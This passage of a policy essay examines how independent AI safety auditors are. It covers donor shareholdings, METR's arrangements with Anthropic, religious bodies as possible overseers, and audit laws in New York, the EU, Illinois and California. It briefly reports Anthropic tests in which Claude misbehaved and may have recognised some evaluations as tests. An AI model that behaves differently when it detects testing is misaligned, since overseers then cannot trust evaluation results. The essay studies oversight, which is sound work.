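If Coefficient Giving changed its priorities, several organisations might have to cut staff in the same year. Their researchers also have a reason not to annoy it, because a young evaluator may expect to apply one day for one of its grants or for a job at an organisation that depends on its funding.

### Donors with shares in AI companies

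Some of these donors have invested in Anthropic. When the company announced its first large funding round in May 2021, it named Jaan Tallinn as the lead investor, with Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt among the others. Tallinn provides much of the money behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Moskovitz is a main funder of Coefficient Giving, and Schmidt co-founded Schmidt Sciences. The announcement does not show what any of them owns today.

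Bass (2026), a critic writing on X, alleges that Moskovitz moved his Anthropic shares into the Good Ventures Foundation, where they have grown from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months and now make up most of its portfolio. Good Ventures provides most of Coefficient Giving's money, and Bass concludes that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll". That conclusion does not follow, even if the figures are right. METR does not list Coefficient Giving among its donors, and the clearest recent link is the $10 million that Gyges traced through RAND. Anthropic has no obvious way to punish an unfavourable report when the money reaches the evaluator through two other organisations.

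The worry about the donor is more serious. Suppose a foundation holds $7 billion of an AI company's shares, and a damning audit lowers their value by 5%. The foundation loses $350 million, or about 26 times METR's revenue in 2025. Its staff may be willing to accept that loss for the sake of safety, but outsiders should not have to take this on trust. The foundation could sell the shares, or give the auditor several years' funding in cash before the work starts.

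OpenAI has an even closer tie to a foundation. When it reorganised in October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation kept control of the company and about 26% of its shares, then worth some $130 billion. The foundation promised $25 billion for health and for making society more resilient to AI. Some of that money could fund excellent research on testing, but none of it should pay for an audit of OpenAI, no matter how distinguished the auditor is.

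A sensible rule would bar foundations that have more than a few per cent of their wealth tied to the company under audit. Barring every foundation with AI shares would exclude almost every large endowment, because they own some Microsoft and Google through ordinary investment funds.

### Gifts from employees

METR used to accept limited gifts from employees of frontier AI companies, but its *Why donate?* now rules out any donation that they make or direct. AVERI accepts donations from these employees unless they are executives. Brundage told Fortune that these donors "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. That may well be true, but they also usually own shares in their employer and may prefer the kind of audit it could pass.

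AVERI's policy is easier to defend than the same policy would be at METR, because AVERI does not plan to become a regular auditor. But AVERI helps write the standards that auditors will use, and a lenient standard would benefit a company for longer than a single lenient report would.

This question will probably become more pressing. In January 2026 Dario Amodei wrote that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. If the company goes public, its founders and staff could become some of the largest donors in AI safety. A rule like METR's would exclude their direct gifts, but it is less clear whether it would cover gifts from someone who left the company last year, or from a foundation that was set up by former employees but chooses its own grants. Evaluators would do well to decide this before they are offered such gifts.

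### Does access make evaluators polite?

A nonprofit that accepts no money from a company may still depend on the company's permission. When METR reviewed the February risk report, Anthropic could redact confidential material and veto the whole review. It did neither, and METR published a review that called the company's evidence inadequate. METR said it wanted to get rid of general vetoes in future, and its later agreement to embed evaluators at Anthropic gave the company no veto over METR's risk analysis.

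This is some evidence that access has not made METR timid, but it is weaker than it looks, because a veto can influence a review even if nobody uses it. METR showed Anthropic a list of its disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April, and nobody outside the two organisations can compare those with the final text. METR could publish the early drafts a year later, with any secrets removed and the company's comments included. Readers could then see whether the wording had been softened, for example from "critical" to "significant".

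A foundation can also promise to cover a nonprofit evaluator's losses if a company shuts it out. For example, it could pay for salaries and computing for a year while the evaluator looks for other work, though it couldn't replace the lost access.

### Whose idea of danger?

Critics also complain that donors choose which dangers count. In the Washington Examiner, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) makes this charge against groups that warn the public about AI. Bass goes further and describes a loop in which Anthropic's rising value funds alarming articles and the alarm creates demand for evaluators like METR, with the same donors behind both the alarm and the evaluators.

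In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) replies that industry insiders and political groups are promoting much of this story because they want the public to think AI is best left unregulated. He concedes that many well-funded groups are trying to spread their message about AI risk, and that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism. He also has a stake in the argument, since he runs a campaign group that received one of OpenAI's subpoenas.

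Both sides mostly argue about each other's motives, which cannot settle whether the evaluators' findings are right. METR's record does not fit Bass's story well. An organisation that profited from alarm would have little reason to conclude, in two reviews, that the catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It also wouldn't gain much from a trial suggesting that AI tools slowed programmers down.

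The charge is stronger when it concerns which subjects get studied. METR's mission statement starts from the possibility that humanity could lose control of AI. That is a legitimate subject, and few others were willing to fund work on it. But METR's reviews don't cover algorithms that wrongly cut people off from benefits. CDT warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than it protects the public.

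Flexner's inspections show how much harm a donor's unexamined assumptions can do. Many of the faults he found were real, and medical training improved. But he thought only two of the seven Black medical schools were worth keeping, and the other five closed. In a segregated country, this left Black Americans with far fewer doctors, and no elected body had made that choice. More accurate measurements of the schools' laboratories would not have prevented this harm, because it came from his view of what the schools were for.

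The field is more varied than its critics suggest. Geoffrey Hinton, who fears that AI could take over, and Arvind Narayanan, who has argued that AI is a normal technology, both signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter on embedded evaluators. Transluce first used the AEF-1 standard for an evaluation about mental health. Donors who want to answer the criticism could fund more work like that and let people outside their circle choose the subjects.

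### Groups that speak for the people affected

Civil rights groups were testing for hidden discrimination long before AI audits existed. In housing, they send two people with similar incomes but different skin colours to ask about the same flat, and compare what the landlord tells them. The National Fair Housing Alliance adapted this method to software. It invented a property company and submitted advertisements to Facebook that excluded groups such as families with children. Facebook approved the advertisements, and the Alliance and other groups sued. In March 2019 Facebook agreed to stop advertisers of housing, jobs and credit from targeting people by age, gender or postcode.

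The test required no special access, and its findings carried weight because housing discrimination is illegal. But it had the usual limits of an outside test. Academics reported within weeks that Facebook's own software still showed some job and housing advertisements to very uneven audiences, even when the advertisers had asked for broad ones.

Nonprofit organisations and foundations could contribute to an audit of an AI system before testing begins. A tenants' organisation, for example, will know that people give up on an online form halfway through, which an engineer looking only at completed applications would miss. It can collect complaints, find people willing to be interviewed, and say which mistakes do the most harm. It can also advise lawmakers on which risks need outside checks.

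Nonprofit organisations and foundations should not make the final decision on whether a particular AI system passes an audit, because campaigners have interests of their own. Most also lack the technical staff to judge whether model weights are secure, and they do not need to hire such staff.

Nonprofits' funding deserves the same scrutiny as everyone else's. CDT takes some of its funding from technology companies. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of those companies, has refused all corporate money since mid-2022, according to Longterm Wiki's *AI Now Institute*. For routine work, Consumer Reports, the American product-testing charity, has a better funding model than either. It takes no advertising, buys the products it tests in ordinary shops, and gets much of its income from readers who want buying advice. This model would suit tests of chatbots and home assistants quite well,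 but readers are less likely to subscribe for reports on the safeguards inside a company's data centre.

The simplest way to involve these groups would be to give them seats on the body that sets the audit criteria, with a right to see the public evidence and publish a dissent. They would need funding to take part, because a frontier company can send lawyers and scientists to every meeting, while a tenants' group may have to choose between reading a long risk report and doing its regular work. Foundations could pay for the group's time and for a technical adviser of its choice.

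## What religious bodies could do

Religious bodies also speak for people whom AI affects, and the largest have far more members and money than a tenants' group. Their income comes mainly from believers and investments, so an AI company can't easily threaten it. They already criticise AI companies on moral grounds, own shares in some of them and bring rivals together. They also certify food. Each of these roles meets some of the requirements of an audit.

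| Role | What helps | What an audit would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Moral critic | Freedom to speak, and an audience | Private evidence, and criteria precise enough to test |
| Convener | Rivals accept the invitation | Power over what the guests do afterwards |
| Shareholder | A legal right to put requests to a listed company | Enough votes to win, and no stake in the share price |
| Certifier | Long experience of inspecting food factories | Technical staff, and agreed standards for AI |

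### The pope as critic

Pope Leo XIV presented his encyclical *Magnifica humanitas* in May 2026, with Olah among the speakers. According to Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI*, the encyclical calls for AI to be "disarmed". The pope wants people to drop the assumption that "technical power automatically confers the right to govern", without rejecting AI itself. He also argues that nobody should impose algorithmic power from above in an opaque and unilateral way.

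Auditors seldom ask what entitles a company to make a decision alone. Under the pope's argument, that question applies to Anthropic's rewritten scaling policy, for example, and he didn't need access to the company's files to make the argument.

It would be hard to audit a company against such a broad principle, though. Anthropic's redactions to METR's report look unilateral, for example, but they are less opaque because the company let METR tell readers about them. Someone would have to turn the principle into a rule, such as a right to have an outsider review every redaction, before an auditor could reach a verdict.

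Papal criticism does not always persuade people, even Catholics. Nan Li and colleagues compared surveys of Americans taken before and after Pope Francis published his 2015 encyclical on the environment. Overall, people who had heard of the encyclical were no more worried about climate change than people who hadn't. Liberals who had heard of it were more concerned than other liberals, while conservatives who had heard of it were less concerned than other conservatives. Conservative Catholics who knew of it also trusted the pope less on the subject.

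Churches have had more success with specific demands. In the late 1990s they were central to Jubilee 2000, a campaign to cancel the debts of poor countries. In 1999 the leaders of the largest rich economies agreed to much greater debt relief. Finance ministers had other reasons to act, but the campaigners had asked for something that particular people could do by a particular date. A church that wanted better oversight of AI could similarly ask each AI company to allow unannounced inspections.

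### The Rome Call

The Vatican's *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2020) set out six principles: transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. Microsoft and IBM were among the first to sign. Muslim and Jewish leaders signed in 2023, and leaders of several Asian religions followed at a ceremony in Hiroshima in 2024. Other religious groups have written their own statements, including one that a group of American evangelicals published in 2019.

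According to the Rome Call website, signatories "commit to follow and comply with" the principles. The Rome Call assigns nobody to check whether they do. It requires no reports, sets no deadlines and contains no penalties, though it says that legal regulation is indispensable in some cases. Fortune (2020) predicted that critics might find it vague and lacking enforcement.

The wording would also be hard to audit against. The 2020 text says that AI systems must "in principle" be explainable, while the website says they must be "understandable to all". Most AI models fail the second test, because even their developers don't fully understand them, but a company could argue that its model passes the first. The reliability principle requires only that systems work reliably, without saying how often they may fail.

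The Rome Call's organisers say on its website that signing involves significant costs and industrial commitment. This may be true, but without reports nobody can tell which changes the signatories would have made anyway. The Rome Call singles out face recognition as a risk to human rights. In June 2020, less than four months after signing, IBM said it would stop selling general-purpose face recognition, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police until there was a national law governing it. But both announcements came during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, and the protests are a likelier explanation.

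The Vatican is still recruiting signatories to the Rome Call for AI Ethics. When Salesforce signed in October 2025, the Pontifical Academy for Life's *Salesforce signs the Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2025) quoted the academy's president on the importance of "translating ethics into practice". Leon Sullivan, a Baptist minister who sat on the board of General Motors, went further in putting ethics into practice. In 1977 he wrote a code for American companies in South Africa that called for equal pay and unsegregated workplaces. The companies that signed answered a questionnaire every year, and the consulting firm Arthur D. Little graded them.

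The grades relied heavily on the companies' own reports, so this was a weak audit by the standards discussed earlier, but it still let the public compare signatories. It could not show whether the companies' presence was helping to end apartheid, and in 1987 Sullivan gave up on the code and called on them to leave South Africa. The Vatican could copy the yearly questionnaire quite cheaply, and a university could check a random sample of the answers.

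### Bringing rivals together

An interviewee in AEI's *How the Vatican Is Shaping the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* describes how the Vatican's dialogue with technology leaders began. One visitor took a highlighted copy of a papal speech from his jacket and told the pope, "we are scared too. Let's do something together."

A visitor would probably not say this to a regulator or a competitor. A religious host can offer a private conversation with someone who isn't trying to sell anything or build a legal case. The Vatican has used this position before. In 1978 Argentina and Chile nearly went to war over islands at the tip of South America, and a papal mediator helped them reach a treaty in 1984. Both countries were mostly Catholic, so this is weaker evidence that a pope could mediate between, say, American and Chinese AI companies.

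A religious body could convene the kind of panel suggested earlier for the dispute over METR's unredacted report, and help choose members whom both Anthropic and the British MPs trust.

The roles of convener and critic can conflict. A church that had just accused a company of misleading the public would find it harder to persuade that company to join discussions, so it might be better for different religious bodies to take on the two roles.

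### Sisters with shares

In 1971 the Episcopal Church asked General Motors' shareholders to vote for leaving South Africa. The proposal lost overwhelmingly, and the company left 15 years later under pressure from many sources. Religious investors have filed shareholder resolutions ever since. The Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility (ICCR) is now a coalition of more than 300 faith-based and other investors with over $4 trillion between them.

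Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) found that the number of proposals about AI at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta reached double digits for the first time in 2026. Religious investors often work alongside secular ones. The table includes requests that may not have come from a religious body, because religious and secular requests face the same obstacles.

| Company | Request | Votes in favour |
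|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, 2025 | Publish an independent assessment of how its AI-driven advertising affects human rights | 14.29% |
| Palantir, 2026 | Assess how its products and services affect human rights | 13% |
| Meta, 2026 | Report on its oversight of the data used in AI | About 10% |

All three failed. The Alphabet request, listed in the database of the investor network PRI, came closest to a request for an audit, because a third party would have done the work and the company would have published the result. But Alphabet could have left out confidential information, so readers might have faced the same problem as with METR's redacted report.

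The percentages understate investors' interest. The founders of Palantir, which sells AI tools to governments, control 49.99% of the votes, according to Global Sisters Report. If they opposed the proposal, at least a quarter of the other votes cast were in favour. Minette (2026), who works for the investment arm of the Sisters of Mercy, points out that Mark Zuckerberg owns 14% of Meta but has nearly 60% of the votes. All ten shareholder proposals at Meta failed in 2026, according to Barchart's *Meta Platforms investors reject proposals as Zuckerberg bets big on AI*.

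Alphabet's shareholders also rejected all ten shareholder proposals that year. One would have given every share a single vote. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) puts its support at 31%, but estimates that it would have won 96% without the special shares that carry ten votes each. Religious investors who want an audit therefore have to persuade the founders, who hold most of those special shares.

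Even a winning resolution of this kind is usually only advice to the board. One investor who spoke to Global Sisters Report valued the publicity more than the result, because a vote "took that private conversation public". Publicity is a reasonable aim for a critic. Shareholders can also ask for changes inside the company. One proposal in PRI's *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)* would give the board's audit committee formal responsibility for AI, but that committee would still be part of the company being audited.

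Religious investors do not all want the same thing. Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Rejects Studying AI Risk on Human Rights, Free Speech* (2025) lists Inspire Investing, a conservative Christian fund manager, and SHARE, a Canadian group whose clients include churches, among those behind three separate AI proposals, all of which Alphabet defeated.

Owning shares also gives a religious body a stake in the company's success. The investment arm of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints has reported owning tens of billions of dollars of American shares, with Microsoft, Nvidia and Alphabet among its largest holdings. Under Anthropic's standard, an evaluator should not hold equity in the company it examines. A religious body that wanted to certify an AI company would therefore have to sell its shares in that company and give up the right to file shareholder resolutions there.

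### Why people trust kosher labels

Kosher certification is the best example of religious inspectors checking a modern industry. Jewish dietary law forbids some foods, such as pork, and some combinations, such as meat with milk. A shopper can't see whether a factory made a biscuit with animal fat, or whether it used the same machine for a forbidden product an hour earlier. More than 300 private agencies certify food in the United States, according to Timothy Lytton's 2013 book *Kosher*, and the process usually works like this:

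1. A food company gives the agency a list of every ingredient, its supplier, and the equipment that touches it.
2. The agency's rabbis decide what has to change. The company signs a contract, pays a fee and agrees to let inspectors in.
3. Inspectors visit without notice. A simple factory may see them a few times a year, while a meat plant may have one present all the time.
4. If the company breaks the rules, the agency can withdraw its symbol and warn the public. The symbol is a trademark, so the agency can sue anyone who uses it without permission.

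A company chooses and pays its kosher certification agency, as in the auditee-pays model. This arrangement worked badly a century ago in New York's kosher meat trade, where butchers often paid their supervisors directly and fraud was common. Large agencies later put inspectors on their own payroll, so inspectors no longer had to fear losing a butcher's wage if they reported a problem.

Lytton judges the modern kosher certification system highly reliable and gives several reasons. A big agency has thousands of clients and can afford to lose any one of them. Many inspectors believe that letting something non-kosher through would lead other Jews to break a religious law. Strictly observant customers follow certification news closely, and a specialist magazine publishes warnings about mislabelled products.

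Competition could have encouraged kosher certification agencies to be lenient, but they also depend on each other. A soup that one agency certifies may contain a flavouring that another certifies. If the second agency carelessly approved a flavouring that isn't kosher, the soup isn't kosher either, so the first agency has a reason to watch its rival and to refuse ingredients from agencies it doesn't trust.

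Kosher certification can fail, particularly with meat, because selling ordinary meat at kosher prices can be very profitable. In 2013 a private investigator filmed workers at a kosher meat shop in Los Angeles unloading boxes while the inspector was absent. The certifier withdrew its approval just before Passover, one of the busiest times of the year. That an outsider discovered this suggests that a watchful community can catch what a certifier misses, but nobody knows how many cheats have gone unnoticed.

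A kosher symbol also certifies only that food meets kosher law. In 2008 immigration officers arrested 389 workers at Agriprocessors in Iowa, then the country's largest kosher meat plant. State investigators reported that children had worked there, but the meat was still kosher. Rabbis from the Conservative movement, a branch of Judaism less strict than Orthodoxy, proposed a second seal for the fair treatment of workers, but it never became common.

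### What AI would need to copy it

An AI audit agency could adopt some of these practices immediately, such as making surprise visits, paying its inspectors itself, and licensing a trademarked symbol that it can withdraw. The conditions that keep kosher agencies honest would be harder to reproduce.

- **Rules:** rabbis disagree about details, but they work from a large body of settled law and can usually say whether an ingredient is allowed. Nobody has comparable rules for whether a model's safeguards are strong enough.
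- **Clients:** an agency for frontier AI would have only a handful.
- **Customers:** a shopper can buy a different biscuit. A hospital that has built its software on one company's model can't switch nearly as easily.
- **Temptation:** kosher ingredients often cost a biscuit maker little extra, so cheating would save little. An AI company that skipped a safety step could reach the market weeks before its rivals, which makes AI more like the meat trade.

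Mutual dependence may be the easiest of the agencies' advantages to create. If one agency certifies a model and another certifies a hospital product built on it, the second could refuse to rely on the first agency's certification until it had checked how that agency works. At least one well-informed party would then have a reason to look for leniency.

### Anthropic's guests

In autumn 2025 Olah began contacting religious thinkers, and Anthropic later brought dozens of them to private meetings. The Salt Lake Tribune's *Religious scholars met with Anthropic. What they heard stunned them* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, reports that many of them had to sign nondisclosure agreements covering the company's unpublished research. Anthropic also insisted that key parts of many conversations stay confidential.

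About 15 Christian thinkers attended meetings in late March 2026. According to Scientific American, a later meeting included Jews, Hindus, Sikhs, Mormons and Greek Orthodox Christians. *Anthropic consults Hindu monk to discuss AI ethics* (Ramesh, 2026) reports another consultation. The main subjects were how to give Claude a good character and whether it might be conscious.

In *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026), Anthropic says it met people from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups to learn how good character forms and to share what it knew about AI. It says it does not want to align Claude with any one tradition. The account does not mention the nondisclosure agreements.

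At least one meeting led to an experiment. After scholars of character formation talked about how a mentor can act as an external conscience, Anthropic gave Claude a tool it could use mid-task to get a short reminder of its ethical commitments. When Anthropic built the tool into the way Claude makes decisions, the model misbehaved markedly less on several tests. The company does not yet know how much of the improvement came from the reminder and how much from pausing to use the tool. The tests were Anthropic's own, and Claude may have recognised some of them as tests, but outsiders could repeat the experiment.

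Attendees were mostly positive. The theologian Brian Patrick Green rejected the charge of "ethics washing" and told Scientific American that Anthropic seemed sincere, though he recalled that people at his meeting were unsure what to do with the advice. Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher at Notre Dame, was impressed by how rigorously Anthropic engaged with religion compared with other companies, according to Fortune's *Tech leaders want to use religion to teach AI right from wrong* (2026). Another attendee wrote in Religion News Service's *I went to Anthropic's ethics gathering* (2026) that they left convinced wisdom traditions had a key role to play.

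The guests at the meetings advised Anthropic, so their work was closest to consultancy and far from an audit. Anthropic chose and hosted them, and it controlled the confidential research they saw. They had no criteria to check the company against and no duty to report to the public. Carissa Véliz, an AI ethicist at Oxford, suggests judging companies by their actions and incentives instead of trying to work out whether they are sincere.

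The confidentiality agreements are fairly ordinary, since METR also accepts such terms in exchange for access. Twenty religious and philosophical thinkers who had been involved in the company's efforts still spoke to the Times, but a reader can't tell what they left out.

A less obvious threat to independence is that Anthropic changed some of its guests' minds. Many arrived doubting that AI models could have feelings. Most of the doubters seem to have left at least willing to consider it, and a few came to believe it. Some thought Anthropic seemed quite concerned with protecting Claude. Olah may have had good evidence, in which case the guests were right to change their minds, but the company chose what evidence they saw. Guests who accept that Claude might deserve moral consideration could feel differently about testing it harshly or shutting it down.

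The Vatican seems to have kept more distance. Olah read an advance copy of the encyclical and was alarmed, particularly by the pope's position against AI consciousness. According to The Catholic Herald's *Anthropic co-founder nearly pulled out of Magnifica Humanitas launch* (2026), which relies on the Times report, he proposed withdrawing Anthropic from the launch. He eventually supported the event despite his disagreement, because he felt a responsibility to voice his concerns.

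The pope apparently did not change his position to keep a famous guest, which is decent evidence that the Church's judgement was independent on this point. The Vatican also had little to lose if Olah stayed away. A scholar who hopes to be invited back to San Francisco has more reason to be tactful, and an evaluator who needs Anthropic's permission to work has even more.

### Whose morality?

Sam Altman has said that ChatGPT should reflect a "weighted average" of humanity's moral view. Believers and scholars told Fortune that religion does not work like this, because traditions often contradict each other. Webb Keane, an anthropologist at the University of Michigan, objects to treating religion as a rule book that companies can extract principles from. He thinks this approach favours Christianity, Judaism and Islam, which rely heavily on scripture, and distorts faiths that do not see themselves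 mainly as systems of ethics.

No single tradition could represent most people. The Pew Research Center estimated that Christians made up about 29% of the world's population in 2020, Muslims 26%, and people with no religion 24%. Members of the same faith also disagree, as conservative Catholics' reaction to the environmental encyclical shows. A body that sets audit criteria could include several religious members alongside secular ones, and publish their disagreements instead of averaging them.

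Religious bodies also have few people who could test a frontier model. They can hire or borrow experts, as kosher agencies hire people who understand food chemistry. The Vatican has an academy of sciences, whose members need not be Catholic. But Pope Francis appointed Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, to it in 2024, and Hassabis would have to recuse himself from any work on AI companies.

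In the United States, the Constitution limits how much public authority a religious auditor could have. A Massachusetts law once let churches block liquor licences for nearby restaurants. The Supreme Court struck it down in 1982 because it gave a religious body a power that belongs to the government. Courts would almost certainly strike down a law that let a church decide which AI models could go on sale.

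A religious certifier would therefore have to persuade people to trust it voluntarily, including people who do not share its faith. Kosher agencies have managed this. Lytton estimates that only about 8% of the Americans who buy food because it is kosher are religious Jews. Many of the others think the label means somebody has checked the food carefully.

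## Laws that require audits or license auditors

A kosher agency has to earn people's trust, but a legislature can simply order a company to let an auditor in. It can also take milder steps, and news reports often confuse these with an order:

- **A duty to have an audit.** Illinois will require the largest frontier AI companies to hire an outside auditor every year.
- **A licence for auditors.** California will decide who may carry out certain AI audits and who may use an official title.
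- **A reward for volunteers.** Connecticut will let companies ask for an outside check, which may help them if someone sues.

If a law requires audits but doesn't license auditors, each company has to judge for itself whether its auditor is competent. Licensing may produce excellent auditors, but they may have no clients if audits are optional. Rewarding companies that get audited avoids compulsion, but the companies that most need an audit are the least likely to ask for one.

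### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. An employer that uses such software to screen applicants must have an independent auditor calculate the software's impact ratios every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the software. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

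For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students search 391 employers' websites for the required documents. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants.

This does not prove that the other employers broke the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if it largely decides the outcome, for example because its score counts for more than any other factor. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool meets this test. If a manager looks at every application before rejecting it, the employer may conclude that the law doesn't apply, and outsiders can't easily check whether that's right.

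Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. American regulators have traditionally suspected discrimination when the ratio is lower than that. An employer with a worse result could have dropped the tool, decided that the law did not cover it, or kept the audit private. The published audits are therefore weak evidence about the typical hiring tool.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed how well the city was enforcing the law. The responsible department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in two years. It had also checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. The staff also called the city's helpline with test complaints about hiring software, and three-quarters of the calls went to the wrong place.

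Enforcement that relied on complaints was unlikely to work, because applicants rarely know that software rejected them. The penalties are also small, starting at no more than $500 for a first violation. An employer that publishes a very low impact ratio has complied with Local Law 144 and may keep using the tool, although it could face a claim under ordinary discrimination law.

### Europe's audits of online platforms

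The European Union's Digital Services Act requires a yearly audit of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The audits cover areas such as illegal content, advertising, and risks to children and elections. Google and Meta own several of these services, but the audits cover the platforms, not the companies' frontier AI models.

Each company chooses and pays its auditor, under fairly detailed rules on independence. The auditor may not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to sell it any in the 12 months after. It cannot audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, and its fee may not depend on the result.

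The first audit reports appeared in late 2024. Large accounting firms did much of the work. EY audited Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and Google Search, and KPMG audited TikTok. The consultancy FTI audited X, and a specialist firm, Holistic AI, audited Wikipedia.

The auditors reached a separate conclusion on each duty. Many services failed at least one, so paying the auditor did not guarantee a pass. But a single failure makes the auditor's overall opinion of a platform negative, so readers have to study the details to learn whether the failure was a late form or a serious danger to children.

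Critics found deeper problems in the reports. The law requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against risks, but auditors often relied on the platform's own interpretation of such terms. Some auditors also declined to reach a conclusion on duties that the European Commission was already investigating, and these were often the duties that mattered most to the public.

A platform that gets a bad audit report has a month to explain what it will fix, or why it won't. The Commission and a national regulator receive the full report, and the public later gets a version without the confidential parts. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, but it has to establish the breach itself. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for misleading users with paid blue ticks, running an inadequate advertising database and obstructing researchers' access to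 public data. The investigation that led to the fine began before X's first audit report existed.

The law also gives researchers the right to ask for public data, such as posts and view counts. Since October 2025, approved researchers can also apply for internal data to study serious risks in the EU. Applicants must be affiliated with a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose the project's funding, keep the data secure and publish the results free of charge. A national regulator decides who qualifies, so a platform cannot turn away a researcher just for being critical of it.

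This law deals with much of the problem academics have getting permission from AI companies. It would not let anyone inspect how Anthropic or OpenAI trains a model, but a similar law with stricter security requirements could.

### The newer rules

Lawmakers have since written rules with AI developers in mind. The table sets out the main ones.

| Rule | Who must act | Who defines independence | Who sees the report | What follows a bad one |
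|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million | The law, in two sentences | The public and state officials, both with redactions | The attorney general may sue |
| California SB 813 | Nobody, because audits are voluntary | A state agency, by 2028 | Whoever the company shows it to | Nothing automatic, though a court may take the audit into account |
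| California AB 1405 | Auditors, who must register by 2029 | The law, with detail from the same agency | The auditee | Nothing for the auditee under this law |
| Connecticut's pilot | Nobody, because checks are voluntary | A state department, when it approves organisations | A university institute reports on the pilot as a whole | The company misses a possible advantage in court |
| EU code of practice | Companies that sign it and offer the most capable models | The code, applied by the company that picks the evaluator | The EU's AI Office, with at most a summary for the public | The AI Office can demand changes or impose a fine |

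### Illinois

Illinois was the first American state to require audits of frontier AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The bill passed the state's Senate 52 to 5 and its House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Campaigners had wanted similar clauses in earlier laws in California and New York, but these were dropped, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

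The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. This threshold and the revenue limit leave far less room for dispute about who is covered than there was in New York City. From 1 January 2028, each covered company must hire an auditor every year.

The auditor mainly checks whether the company has published a plan for managing catastrophic risks and followed it. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The Act lists subjects that the plan must cover, such as the security of model weights, but the company decides how strict to be, so it could promise very little and still pass. If the company later weakens the plan, it has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

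An auditor could reasonably ask whether there is enough evidence for a public claim that a model is safe. The same section of the Act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the auditor has to check compliance with the whole section. Companies will probably prefer a narrower reading, and the Act protects statements made reasonably and in good faith.

The auditor has a right to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. This is much better than access only at the company's invitation. But the company may require the auditor to read documents on its premises, and may restrict copying or even note-taking. Nobody is responsible for settling disputes about what an auditor reasonably needs.

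Employees may also hesitate to talk to the auditor. The Act protects safety staff who report serious dangers or violations to officials, managers or certain colleagues, but it does not list the auditor among those recipients. A company could fix this by promising in writing not to punish anyone for answering the auditor's questions.

The Act's rules on auditor independence are limited. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a "financial interest" in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The Act does not define "financial interest". Accenture could audit Anthropic while selling Anthropic's products if the term covers only share ownership, but not if it also covers large business partnerships. The auditor must list its staff's conflicts of interest in the report, but nothing stops the company from replacing a strict auditor the next year.

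The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The law firm Cooley (2026) tells clients that the state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the report. But under the Act, they receive the redacted copy, and any further access they request is also subject to redactions. Another clause keeps unredacted reports held by the state confidential, so lawmakers seem to have expected officials to obtain some of them. The Act would be better if it plainly gave officials the unredacted reports.

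A bad report does not oblige the company to change anything, but the attorney general can sue a company that breaks its own plan, misleads the public or skips the audit. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Even for the smallest company covered, $1 million is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue, so bad publicity will probably worry companies more than the fine.

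### California

California passed two related laws in September 2026, and neither requires an AI company to have an audit. Under SB 813, a state agency must work out by 1 January 2028 how an auditor can qualify as an independent verification organisation (IVO) (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The agency must consider whether applicants have enough technical staff, manage conflicts of interest and make decisions free of control by those they audit. It must also write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO, for example after misleading statements or lapses in computer security.

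An IVO may charge the company it assesses market rates, as long as the amount does not depend on the result. This keeps the auditee-pays model. It must also report to the state every year on its methods and on any funding changes that affect its independence. Those reports will help outsiders judge the auditors, but they don't have to include what the auditors found at any company.

Under the companion law, AB 1405, the state will open a public registry of auditors by 1 January 2029, and from then on only registered auditors may offer or carry out a covered AI audit, according to the official digest on CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). SB 813 uses that term for an audit of the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law. Anyone will be able to report an auditor for misconduct. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration, and the agency can refer the case to the attorney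 general.

A registered auditor has only identified itself and accepted some rules, while an IVO has also convinced the state that it can assess AI risks. Customers may confuse the two, especially since registered auditors must print their registration numbers in advertisements.

An early version of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking a job with an auditee for 12 months after an audit, and from auditing anyone who had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final law drops both bans. It forbids auditors to seek, negotiate or accept a job with the auditee during the audit, and it bars any employment tie that could reasonably be expected to impair their independence. This would cover job talks like those between a METR evaluator and Anthropic during an assessment, if the assessment counted as a covered audit. But an auditor could still write a lenient report and apply for a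 job at the company as soon as the audit ends.

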